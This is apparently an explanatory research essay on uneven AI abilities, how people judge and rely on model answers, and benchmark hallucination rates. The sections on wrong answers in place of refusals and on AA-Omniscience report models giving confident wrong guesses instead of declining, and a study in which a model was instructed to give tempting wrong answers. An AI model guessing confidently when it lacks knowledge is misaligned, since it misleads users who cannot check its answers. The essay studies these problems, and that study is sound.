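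In a separate analysis, the paper left the time trend in the scores and removed the general factor. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. The paper interprets them as trade-offs in which a model gains one ability at the expense of another, but removing the general factor would produce about the same average without any trade-offs. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the general factor, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4.

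Correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative. With the general factor removed, scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (+0.59), while scores in graduate-level science and school arithmetic were negatively correlated (−0.80). Among the newest models in the data, a second factor seemed to separate "depth of search" from "breadth of recall", but there were only four of these models, too few to confirm the distinction.

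### Better than other models or better than people

These studies can make it look as though a model's success in one field predicts success in the rest. It does, but only in comparison with other models. Take three models and a human expert in each of two fields, with invented scores out of 100:

| | Field A | Field B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 35 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 50 |
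| Human expert in the field | 55 | 90 |

Across the models, the correlation between scores in the two fields is 1. Every model beats the human expert in field A and loses badly in field B. If we added 45 points to each model's score in field B, Model 3 would beat the expert there too, but the correlation would still be 1, because adding the same number to every score never changes a correlation. So we can't use the correlation to tell whether models score above or below people.

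The correlation is still useful for choosing between models. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, across categories. If one model is better than another at mathematics, it is therefore reasonable to guess that it is also better at coding. But such guesses can be wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's office tasks, although the two had roughly tied on Epoch's index.

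How far success in one field carries over to others also depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at very different tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

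Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in its data was skill at computer tasks combined with weaker vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named this pattern "Claudiness" because the models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and the benefit apparently didn't extend to advanced mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, and it describes models up to about GPT-5. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with any lasting weakness in mathematics, though Anthropic may have worked on mathematics separately.

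A model can be far better than people in one field and worse in another, whether its performance depends on a single underlying ability or on several separate ones. A single ability could be enough for superhuman proofs but not for a competent research plan, if research plans are harder for models.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that we can rank people, animals and machines on one scale of intelligence. They contrast "familiar" intelligence, which resembles our own, with "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities and makes errors that few people would make. Their argument has four premises:

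1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. There is no neutral way to list these kinds and weigh them against one another, so any overall score is arbitrary.
4. AI systems have a different structure and origin from any animal, so their strengths and weaknesses will probably form an unfamiliar pattern.

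They conclude that excelling at one type of task, such as an IQ test, can't justify assumptions about broader abilities. They apply the same rule to failures. A person fooled by an optical illusion makes a mistake that would seem ridiculous to a creature immune to it, but this doesn't show that the person lacks general intelligence. Likewise, a model that fails at an easy task may be highly intelligent in other respects.

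The definition in the first premise is reasonable, and the second premise is hard to deny. To support it, though, Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that people's intellectual skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50. Their case about AI doesn't need this claim, because they also suggest that IQ-type puzzles correlate with another ability only "in one species", which is enough to block the inference from people to models.

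If a model and a person each do better in some fields, their overall ranking depends on how much weight each field gets. Suppose a model scores 95 in mathematics and 60 in visual perception, and a person scores 70 and 90. With equal weights the person wins by 80 to 77.5, but if mathematics counts double the model wins by about 83 to 77. If the model scored higher in every field, it would win under any weights. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence nearly avoids this problem because it requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think systems that are strong in some fields and weak in others are much more likely.

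The fourth premise is a prediction, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports it. In November a model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet that month the leading models still made mistakes on the easy visual questions of Humanity's First Exam.

Writing a long proof and planning the estate of a family with property in two countries both require a system to keep track of many dependent steps, so success at one is some evidence of success at the other. How strong that evidence is depends on how models' abilities are related, which researchers have to find out by testing models.

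### Jaggedness

Melanie Mitchell makes a related argument in her essay for The Yale Review, using the more common term "jagged intelligence". A system's intelligence is jagged when its performance varies widely between tasks that people find similarly hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) mention an early example in *Human Learning about AI*. ChatGPT passed an exam from a business school's MBA course but couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry".

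Mitchell observes that one human skill often predicts similar skills, and argues that this is not true of AI. Taken literally, this conflicts with Epoch AI's correlations, which show that a model's rank in one field predicts its rank in others. But Mitchell's examples are about differences within a single model, which can solve an advanced problem and fail an elementary one, or answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. Both findings can be true, because models that rank consistently across fields can still share a weakness, as all three models in the invented table did in field B.

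Mitchell warns about memorisation, and also that a system can do well on a test for the wrong reason. In a 2018 study, a neural network accurately identified malignant skin lesions in photographs, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, apparently because doctors had measured the worrying lesions more often. A dermatologist with the same score would probably do well in another clinic, while the network might fail wherever the staff photographed every lesion with a ruler. This is a good reason to doubt that a high score will carry over, but it doesn't show that any particular score is misleading. For instance, the correctness of a computer-checked proof can't depend on an irrelevant cue like the ruler.

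Mitchell's explanation for these uneven abilities is that models learn by predicting text, whereas people have bodies, seek out information and care about the consequences of what they do. This could be correct, but uneven abilities don't prove it. A system with a body and motives could also have them if its training were uneven, and developers who paid for each ability separately would produce the same pattern.

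*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues formally that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies and users don't know where. For example, two models might both be right 90% of the time. One fails at random on a tenth of all questions, while the other is always right on nine of ten equally common kinds of question and always wrong on the tenth. A user who knows about the tenth kind will prefer the second model, since they can ask someone else those questions and rely on the model for the rest. A user who doesn't know may ask only questions of the tenth kind and get only wrong answers.

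### How people generalise from a model's answers

Users learn about a model mostly from its answers to their own questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how someone who has seen a model answer one question forms a belief about whether it will get another right. They call this rule the human generalization function.

They give an example of how a better model can do worse in use. An "arithmetic model" can do arithmetic and nothing else. A "calculus model" can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn earlier. A user correctly decides to use the arithmetic model only for arithmetic, but assumes the calculus model can do all three. If the user has one question of each kind, and a right answer adds 1 point while a wrong answer subtracts *c*, the user scores 1 with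 the arithmetic model and 2 − *c* with the calculus model. The calculus model is at least as good on every question, but the user is worse off with it whenever *c* is greater than 1.

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, medicine and arithmetic.

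For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. It predicted, for example, that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. It also predicted that people would react to a wrong answer 46% of the time and to a right one 32% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that a few good answers convince people that a model is brilliant in general. But people in the survey saw only one answer at a time, and someone who gets good answers about tax, virology and naval history in one afternoon may generalise more.

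Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models. Rather than asking people about these models, they used BERT to estimate the chance, *b*, that a person who had seen a model's answer to one question would give it of answering a second correctly. The score is *b* if the model's actual second answer is right and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, and the average is rescaled so that the best possible result is 1. α sets how much wrong answers matter, and corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

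| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 99% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when wrong answers counted most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. Their reasoning is plausible, but the evidence that GPT-4 fell from best to worst is weak, since it trailed Alpaca by 0.013 on a sample of 500 question pairs and the beliefs were simulated.

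At the 99% threshold, the models' scores are similar, and each is close to the average doubt about the questions that model gets wrong. The simulated person would have given each of the eight models a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed. The real participants' expectations help explain why such failures are hard to foresee. People who saw that the unnamed model had solved an economics problem became more confident that it could do a simple sum. When the researchers gave both questions to Llama-2, it solved the economics problem but got the sum wrong. It also kept track of players who swapped positions in one football puzzle, then failed an almost identical puzzle.

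An earlier paper, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), found that people expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. In its experiment, 203 participants answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how well a partner had done on the same questions. The partner was either a person or an AI system, and the researchers matched the two for accuracy in each subject. Participants who never saw the partner's results rated the AI 3 points above themselves on a 12-question set, but another person only 0.8 points above. Those who saw the results adjusted their estimates, but still expected the AI's scores in different subjects to be much more closely related than a person's. The researchers call this a "general intelligence" bias, and it is the closest these experiments come to showing that people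 infer general ability from breadth.

Dreyfuss and Raux found that people assume what is hard for people is also hard for AI, which could produce such errors. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for people, and its failures were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people found harder, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's results. They also took success on a hard problem as a sign of high overall ability, and failure on an easy one as a sign of low overall ability.

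A second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux tested how this affects decisions. They chose easy problems that people solved more often than the AI (78% to 66%) and hard problems that the AI solved more often than people (66% to 23%). The best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would average 72%, compared with 66% for giving the AI everything. Participants made 60 choices and saw the result of each. At the end, 34% still gave the AI everything when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. So even after this feedback, some people concluded from the AI's strength on hard problems that it must also be better on easy ones.

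The same habit can make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. When the answers were ones a person might have given by mistake, 49% of the parents later chose to receive a link to the chatbot. When the answers were equally useless but stranger, 39% did. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which poor results from one algorithm made people less willing to use even unrelated ones.

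The effect of difficulty may be weaker among people who know more about AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors, but whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, difficulty had an effect mainly among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI. The others may have learned to expect odd failures, but this exploratory result needs to be replicated.

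### Whether jaggedness is shrinking

This jaggedness may be temporary. Leading models no longer struggle to count the letters in "strawberry", and agents improved rapidly on the Remote Labor Index in 2026. If models keep improving in their weak fields, success in one field might eventually become a reliable sign of ability in others.

Models have improved in their weak fields, but the differences between fields may not have shrunk. On a test with a maximum score, whether the gap has shrunk can depend on how we measure it. If a model improves from 90% to 99% in its strong field and from 50% to 90% in its weak one, the gap falls from 40 points to 9. But the model used to make five times as many errors in the weak field as in the strong one, and now it makes ten times as many. Outside such tests there is no maximum score, and models improved so much at mathematics in 2026 that its lead over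 their office work may have grown.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the general factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. This suggests that models became less alike in their strengths, but there were only seven models in each period. The decline is also little evidence of how uneven any one model is, because three models could each have fairly even abilities and still take turns being slightly ahead in different fields. Correlations also tend to fall when all the models score near the top of a test, because the small differences that remain are partly chance.

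To test this directly, researchers could give successive generations of models tasks from many fields that people find equally hard, and measure how much each model's results vary between fields. They would need to keep adding harder tasks so that scores in the models' strong fields didn't reach the maximum.

Judging a model's ability in one field by its success in another could become safer even if models' abilities never become more even. Suppose a model is far better than people at mathematics and only slightly better at law, design and planning. Its abilities would be very uneven, but anyone who assumed that it was better than people at planning because it was better at mathematics would be right. The inference is wrong in fields where a model is still below human level, and the number of those fields is probably falling.

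The remaining weak spots would then be harder to find. If a model fails at 10% of the kinds of question someone might ask, a user who tries 30 kinds at random has a 4% chance of seeing no failures. If it fails at 2%, the chance is 55%. The user of the better model will usually be right to trust it, but is much more likely to first see it fail on a question that matters.

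## Judging answers outside one's own field

A user notices that a model has failed only if they can tell that its answer is wrong, which is hard for someone who asks about many subjects. The argument from breadth to deference depends on the premise that the user cannot check most of the answers.

### Errors a user could notice

Suppose a model answers questions in 20 fields and gets 10% of them wrong in each. A user who is an expert in one field asks it 1,000 questions in a year, spread evenly over all 20. If the user can recognise every error in their own field and none elsewhere, the year looks like this:

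| | User's own field | Other 19 fields | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Wrong answers the user could notice | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Real users probably notice fewer errors, because people mostly ask about what they don't know. If only 10 of the 1,000 questions are in the user's own field, the model still makes about 100 errors, and the user can expect to notice one.

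A language model's breadth hides many of its errors from users. An accountant whose software answers only tax questions can judge everything it produces. But if questions are spread evenly across *n* fields, an expert in one field can notice only 1/*n* of the errors. If a model that makes 100 errors a year expanded from 20 fields to 100 with the same error rate, this expert could notice one error a year instead of five, and the model would seem to have improved.

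The user could avoid this mistake by counting only the answers they were able to judge. They found five errors in 50 such answers, so the model's accuracy is 90%, not the 99.5% suggested by five errors in all 1,000 answers.

Even the correct calculation has two weaknesses. First, the sample may be very small. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a user who can judge 50 answers has about a 0.5% chance of seeing no errors, but a user who can judge 10 has a 35% chance. Second, the user's field may not be typical. If the model is wrong 2% of the time in the user's field and 10% of the time elsewhere, the user will see about one error in 50 answers and miss about 95 in the other 950. Differences of this size are realistic, given how much the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2's statements varied between domains in Giordano and Razniewski's test.

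People can notice some errors outside their own field. Someone who can't program can still see that a program crashes, though not that it stores passwords insecurely. People can also look up simple facts, such as the date of a treaty, though the web was little help to the non-experts who tried GPQA's hard questions. So people can't check most answers unaided, but they could often check more if they had the time or a reason to suspect a particular answer.

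### Judging an answer by how it sounds

People who can't check an answer can still judge how it sounds, and a fluent, long, detailed and confident answer seems more likely to be right than a short and hesitant one. This is a reasonable way to judge people's answers, because a colleague who knows little about influenza vaccines will usually hesitate, answer vaguely or admit to not knowing, and one who gives exact dates has probably looked them up.

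These cues are less useful with a language model, which can write equally well whether or not it knows the facts. When GPT-5.4 wrongly described the Donald L. Conner House, it named an architect and a town. A person who gave those details would almost certainly have a source or be lying.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a model's answers by reading them. They recruited 301 people in the United States, most without specialist knowledge of the topics. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each was right. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

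The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which users don't normally see. For an exam question, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option relative to the others. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

One of their measures is easy to picture. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and see how often the right one received the higher confidence. Someone who guessed would manage 50%, and perfect judgement would give 100%. For the models' ordinary explanations, the results were:

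| Model and questions | Using the model's confidence | Using people's estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78.1% | 59.2% |

The models therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, and very little of it reached the reader.

People's estimates also matched the models' actual accuracy less closely than the models' own confidence did. On the exam questions, people mostly overestimated that accuracy. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50 to 63% right. Someone used to a model that was usually right would overestimate its accuracy on such a set. The choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which matters more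 to anyone deciding what to check.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People trusted answers least when they began with "I am not sure", more when they began with "I am somewhat sure", and most when they began with "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with a statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

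Steyvers and colleagues then tried a correction that matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that a doubtful answer sounded doubtful. They simulated this by keeping only the cases in their existing data where the wording happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A trial with new participants would be stronger evidence, since people who noticed that a model's doubts were informative might rely on them more.

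The correction didn't help people choose better answers. In the exam experiments, participants also picked their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone which answer is right, so this knowledge would be more useful to people who could consult a book or a specialist.

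All three models are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. But readers don't know many more fields than they did in 2024, and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A model can make its answers easier for a reader to judge by declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge. Early language models often failed to answer, but in many cases they had strayed from the question rather than detected a gap in their knowledge.

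*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. The newer models gave more right answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and gave plausible wrong answers to many that the older models had avoided. People asked to mark the outputs often accepted wrong answers as right. At every level of difficulty, the models made mistakes that people did not reliably catch.

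The newest model in that study was GPT-4, from 2023. The trend did not necessarily continue after that, because the leading models of autumn 2026 differ greatly in how often they guess.

The evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The questions are hard and need short, exact answers. One asks for the heating value of a kind of coke, in million British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The model has no web access and is instructed to answer only if it is confident.

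The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. If *i* is the number of wrong answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions the model declined, then:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*i* + *p* + *a*)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a rate of 100%.

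In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Claude Fable 5.2 had more correct answers, so GPT-6.2 Astra guessed often even though it had one of the widest ranges of knowledge.

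The published figures for four other models allow a rough estimate of what a user would see. Artificial Analysis reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists 79% correct answers and a net score of 67 for Fable 5.2, so about 12% of the model's answers must be wrong.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
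| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 guesses slightly more often than Opus 5.5 when it doesn't know, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more. Users can judge how far to trust an answer by comparing the "correct" and "wrong" columns. If we leave out partly correct answers, about one in eight of Fable's answers is wrong, compared with one in five of Opus's and one in 25 of Argon's. These questions are hard, so the shares would be lower for most everyday questions. Web search would probably lower them further, but models may guess more often if users don't tell them to decline when unsure.

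A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, one of the lowest on the results page. The rate also depends on reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

It is hard to say whether models guess less than they used to. GPT-5's guessing rate was 81% in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's was 50% a year later, but Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test in between by removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and rewriting faulty ones. On the new version, the rate for OpenAI's leading model rose from 50% to 59% within about three weeks.

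### How guessing hides gaps in knowledge

Two models might each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The first has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answers about one of the remaining 30 wrongly and declines 29. The second has a rate of 59%, so it answers about 18 wrongly and declines 12.

A user who can't check the answers sees a cautious model answer 71 questions and a guessing model answer 88. The guessing model looks much more knowledgeable, although both know the same amount. An expert in one of 20 fields would expect to catch about one of the guessing model's 18 errors. The cautious model's refusals show the user where its knowledge stops, and a user who regularly sees those limits has less reason to think it knows everything.

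Developers have had a reason to prefer models that guess over models that decline to answer. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they count correct answers and treat a refusal like an error. On a four-option exam, a blank scores nothing, while a random guess scores a quarter of a point on average. The net score on AA-Omniscience removes this incentive by subtracting a point for each wrong answer. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, answering scores *q* − (1 − *q*) on average. This is higher than the zero it would get for declining only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

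A 50% chance of being right is still a lenient threshold for answering. A patient asking about a drug dose would want much better odds than that, while someone trying to remember an actor's name might accept a guess with a 20% chance. A single rule for when to decline can't suit both. Gemini 4 Argon's caution probably also led it to decline some questions it would have got right.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

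An expert who catches a model's errors in one field could use them as a warning about its answers in others. The novelist Michael Crichton thought newspaper readers ignore such warnings. In his account, quoted in *Gell-Mann amnesia and its opposite* (2021), an expert reads an article on their own subject and finds that the journalist has completely misunderstood it, sometimes reversing cause and effect (Crichton called these "wet streets cause rain" stories). The expert then turns the page and trusts what the same newspaper says about something else.

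Crichton named this Gell-Mann amnesia after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it, and joked that the famous name made the idea sound more important. The Mind Collection traces it to a talk he gave in 2002. He offered it as an observation, without data, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. Some people dispute even the first half, that readers find many errors in articles on subjects they know well. In the forum post *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a reader says that good newspapers' articles on the reader's own subject have not been full of errors.

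People who notice a language model's errors in their own field may still trust it in others. A tax adviser might correct a chatbot's answer about capital gains, then accept its advice about a rash. But experiments on how people generalise from an AI's answers point in different directions. The people in Vafa and colleagues' survey rarely let one answer change their expectations about an unrelated question, which seems to fit this pattern. Those in Kelly, Kumar and colleagues' experiment expected an AI's abilities to be fairly uniform, so an error in one subject should make them more doubtful about the rest.

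Readers who find errors in a newspaper's coverage of their own field aren't always wrong to trust the next page. A science reporter's mistakes are fairly weak evidence about the theatre critic's reliability, because they are different people. A chatbot's answers all come from one model, so an error in one field is stronger evidence about the others, although the model's uneven abilities weaken that evidence. An expert can't tell which consideration matters more without knowing something about the model's accuracy in other fields.

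Researchers could test this directly by asking lawyers and doctors to rate a model's answers in both law and medicine. A random half would first review answers from their own field that contained known errors. If the review didn't lower their ratings in the other field, that would look like Gell-Mann amnesia. It would be a mistake only if the model was also less accurate in that field than the ratings implied, so the test would need to measure the model's accuracy there too.

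### What people say about checking

Many people know that AI makes mistakes and say that they check its output. In a survey by Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-information campaigns, 70% of 1,503 US respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11% considered its results very trustworthy. These figures suggest that the public does not widely regard chatbots as infallible.

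The survey also included an open question about whether, why and how people check the results. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources. Another 24% said they rarely or never check, for example because the task is unimportant or checking would use up the time the AI had saved.

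These survey responses are weaker evidence of checking than they seem. Someone who looks up one answer in fifty can truthfully say that they sometimes check, and some respondents used "checking" to mean reading the text for grammar or relevance. People may also exaggerate because careful people are supposed to check. The results can't be corrected for this because nobody observed what the respondents did. Experiments that give people wrong advice and record whether they follow it are a better guide to behaviour.

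The survey is also from May 2025, and habits may have changed since. One respondent checked answers at first but grew more trusting with experience. That is sensible if the answers proved right, but the respondent may just have missed the errors.

About 11% of the people who answered said that they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this fails when an error is hard to detect, and the results from Steyvers and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many errors it would miss. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a user has time to check 100. Checking at random would find about 10 errors. If the user checks the answers that seem least convincing, and their suspicions are as weakly related to the truth as people's estimates were in that study, they would find about 17 errors and miss more than 80. If the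 user could choose by the model's own confidence instead, and it was as informative as the study measured for GPT-3.5, the same 100 checks would find about 32. The calculation assumes that confidence in right answers and in wrong ones follows bell curves of equal width.

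## Whether people trust AI advice too much or too little

The argument that a model's breadth of knowledge leads people to defer to it depends on two assumptions, that people usually act on answers they can't check and that they do so because they think the model reasons well. Experiments can test the first assumption fairly directly. Researchers have found that some people follow wrong advice from an AI and others reject correct advice, sometimes in the same experiment.

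### Four cases of reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. A manager with an hour left before a deadline may rely on a chatbot without trusting it much. Experiments mostly measure reliance, because researchers can observe it. There are four possible cases:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
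| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Following wrong advice once doesn't prove that a person trusts a model too much. If a model is right 90% of the time and a user has no way to tell which answers are wrong, the user does best by always following it, even though about one answer in ten will be wrong. To show that someone gives advice too much weight, researchers need to know how often the advice is right and how well the person could have done without it.

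Average accuracy can hide both too much trust in AI advice and too little. Suppose an AI advises two people on the same 100 questions and is right on 80. The first person follows all of its advice, while the second rejects some of it and gets the answer right whenever the rejected advice was wrong.

| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Final score |
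| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Second person | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Both score 80, the same as the AI alone, but the second person has corrected ten of the AI's mistakes and made ten new ones. Telling this person to trust the AI more would probably reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, so the score might not change.

### Experiments with wrong advice

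Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so the model that gave the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In the first four experiments people could choose whether to see its answer, and in the last one the answer appeared automatically. Everyone was free to say "I don't know" or leave a blank, and this is how often they did:

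| Experiment | Unpaid, no AI | Unpaid, with AI | Paid for accuracy, no AI | Paid for accuracy, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The fall from 44% to 3% was the largest of the five, but "I don't know" almost disappeared every time. People with the AI were also right less often. Across the unpaid groups, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI (about 1.7 right answers out of six) and 9.2% with it (about 0.6). Replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer doesn't lower accuracy, so some people must have given up answers that they would have got right without the AI. In experiment 2, unpaid people with the AI reported an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

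In the paid groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They asked the AI a little less often, and accuracy with the AI rose from 10% to 17% in experiment 2, with similar gains in the next two experiments. Even so, at the rates in experiment 2, someone with the AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, while someone without it would lose about 8 cents.

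These results show that people relied heavily on the AI, but less clearly that they were unreasonable to do so. A right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, so people who were about 75% confident were right to answer rather than say "I don't know". Their mistake was thinking the AI knew the films. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. A person used to such models could easily expect good advice, and participants had no warning that this advice would be worse. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens when the advice is usually right. In that case, saying "I don't know" less often might do little harm.

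Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that people could check for themselves, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

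In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, each with a short explanation. People with access to the model consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the model was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They were also more confident (77% compared with 65% for people who worked alone), and their confidence didn't reliably fall as the number of wrong answers rose.

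Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. It resembles automation bias, an older term for accepting a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. But the 79.8% figure overstates how often the model changed people's minds. People who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those counted as following the model would presumably have given the same tempting answer anyway.

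The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the model on 53% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. If they would otherwise have done as well as the people who worked alone, their accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they consulted it. The benefit from right advice was larger, so access to a model that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%. Anyone who looked only at the average would miss the fall on the puzzles the model got wrong.

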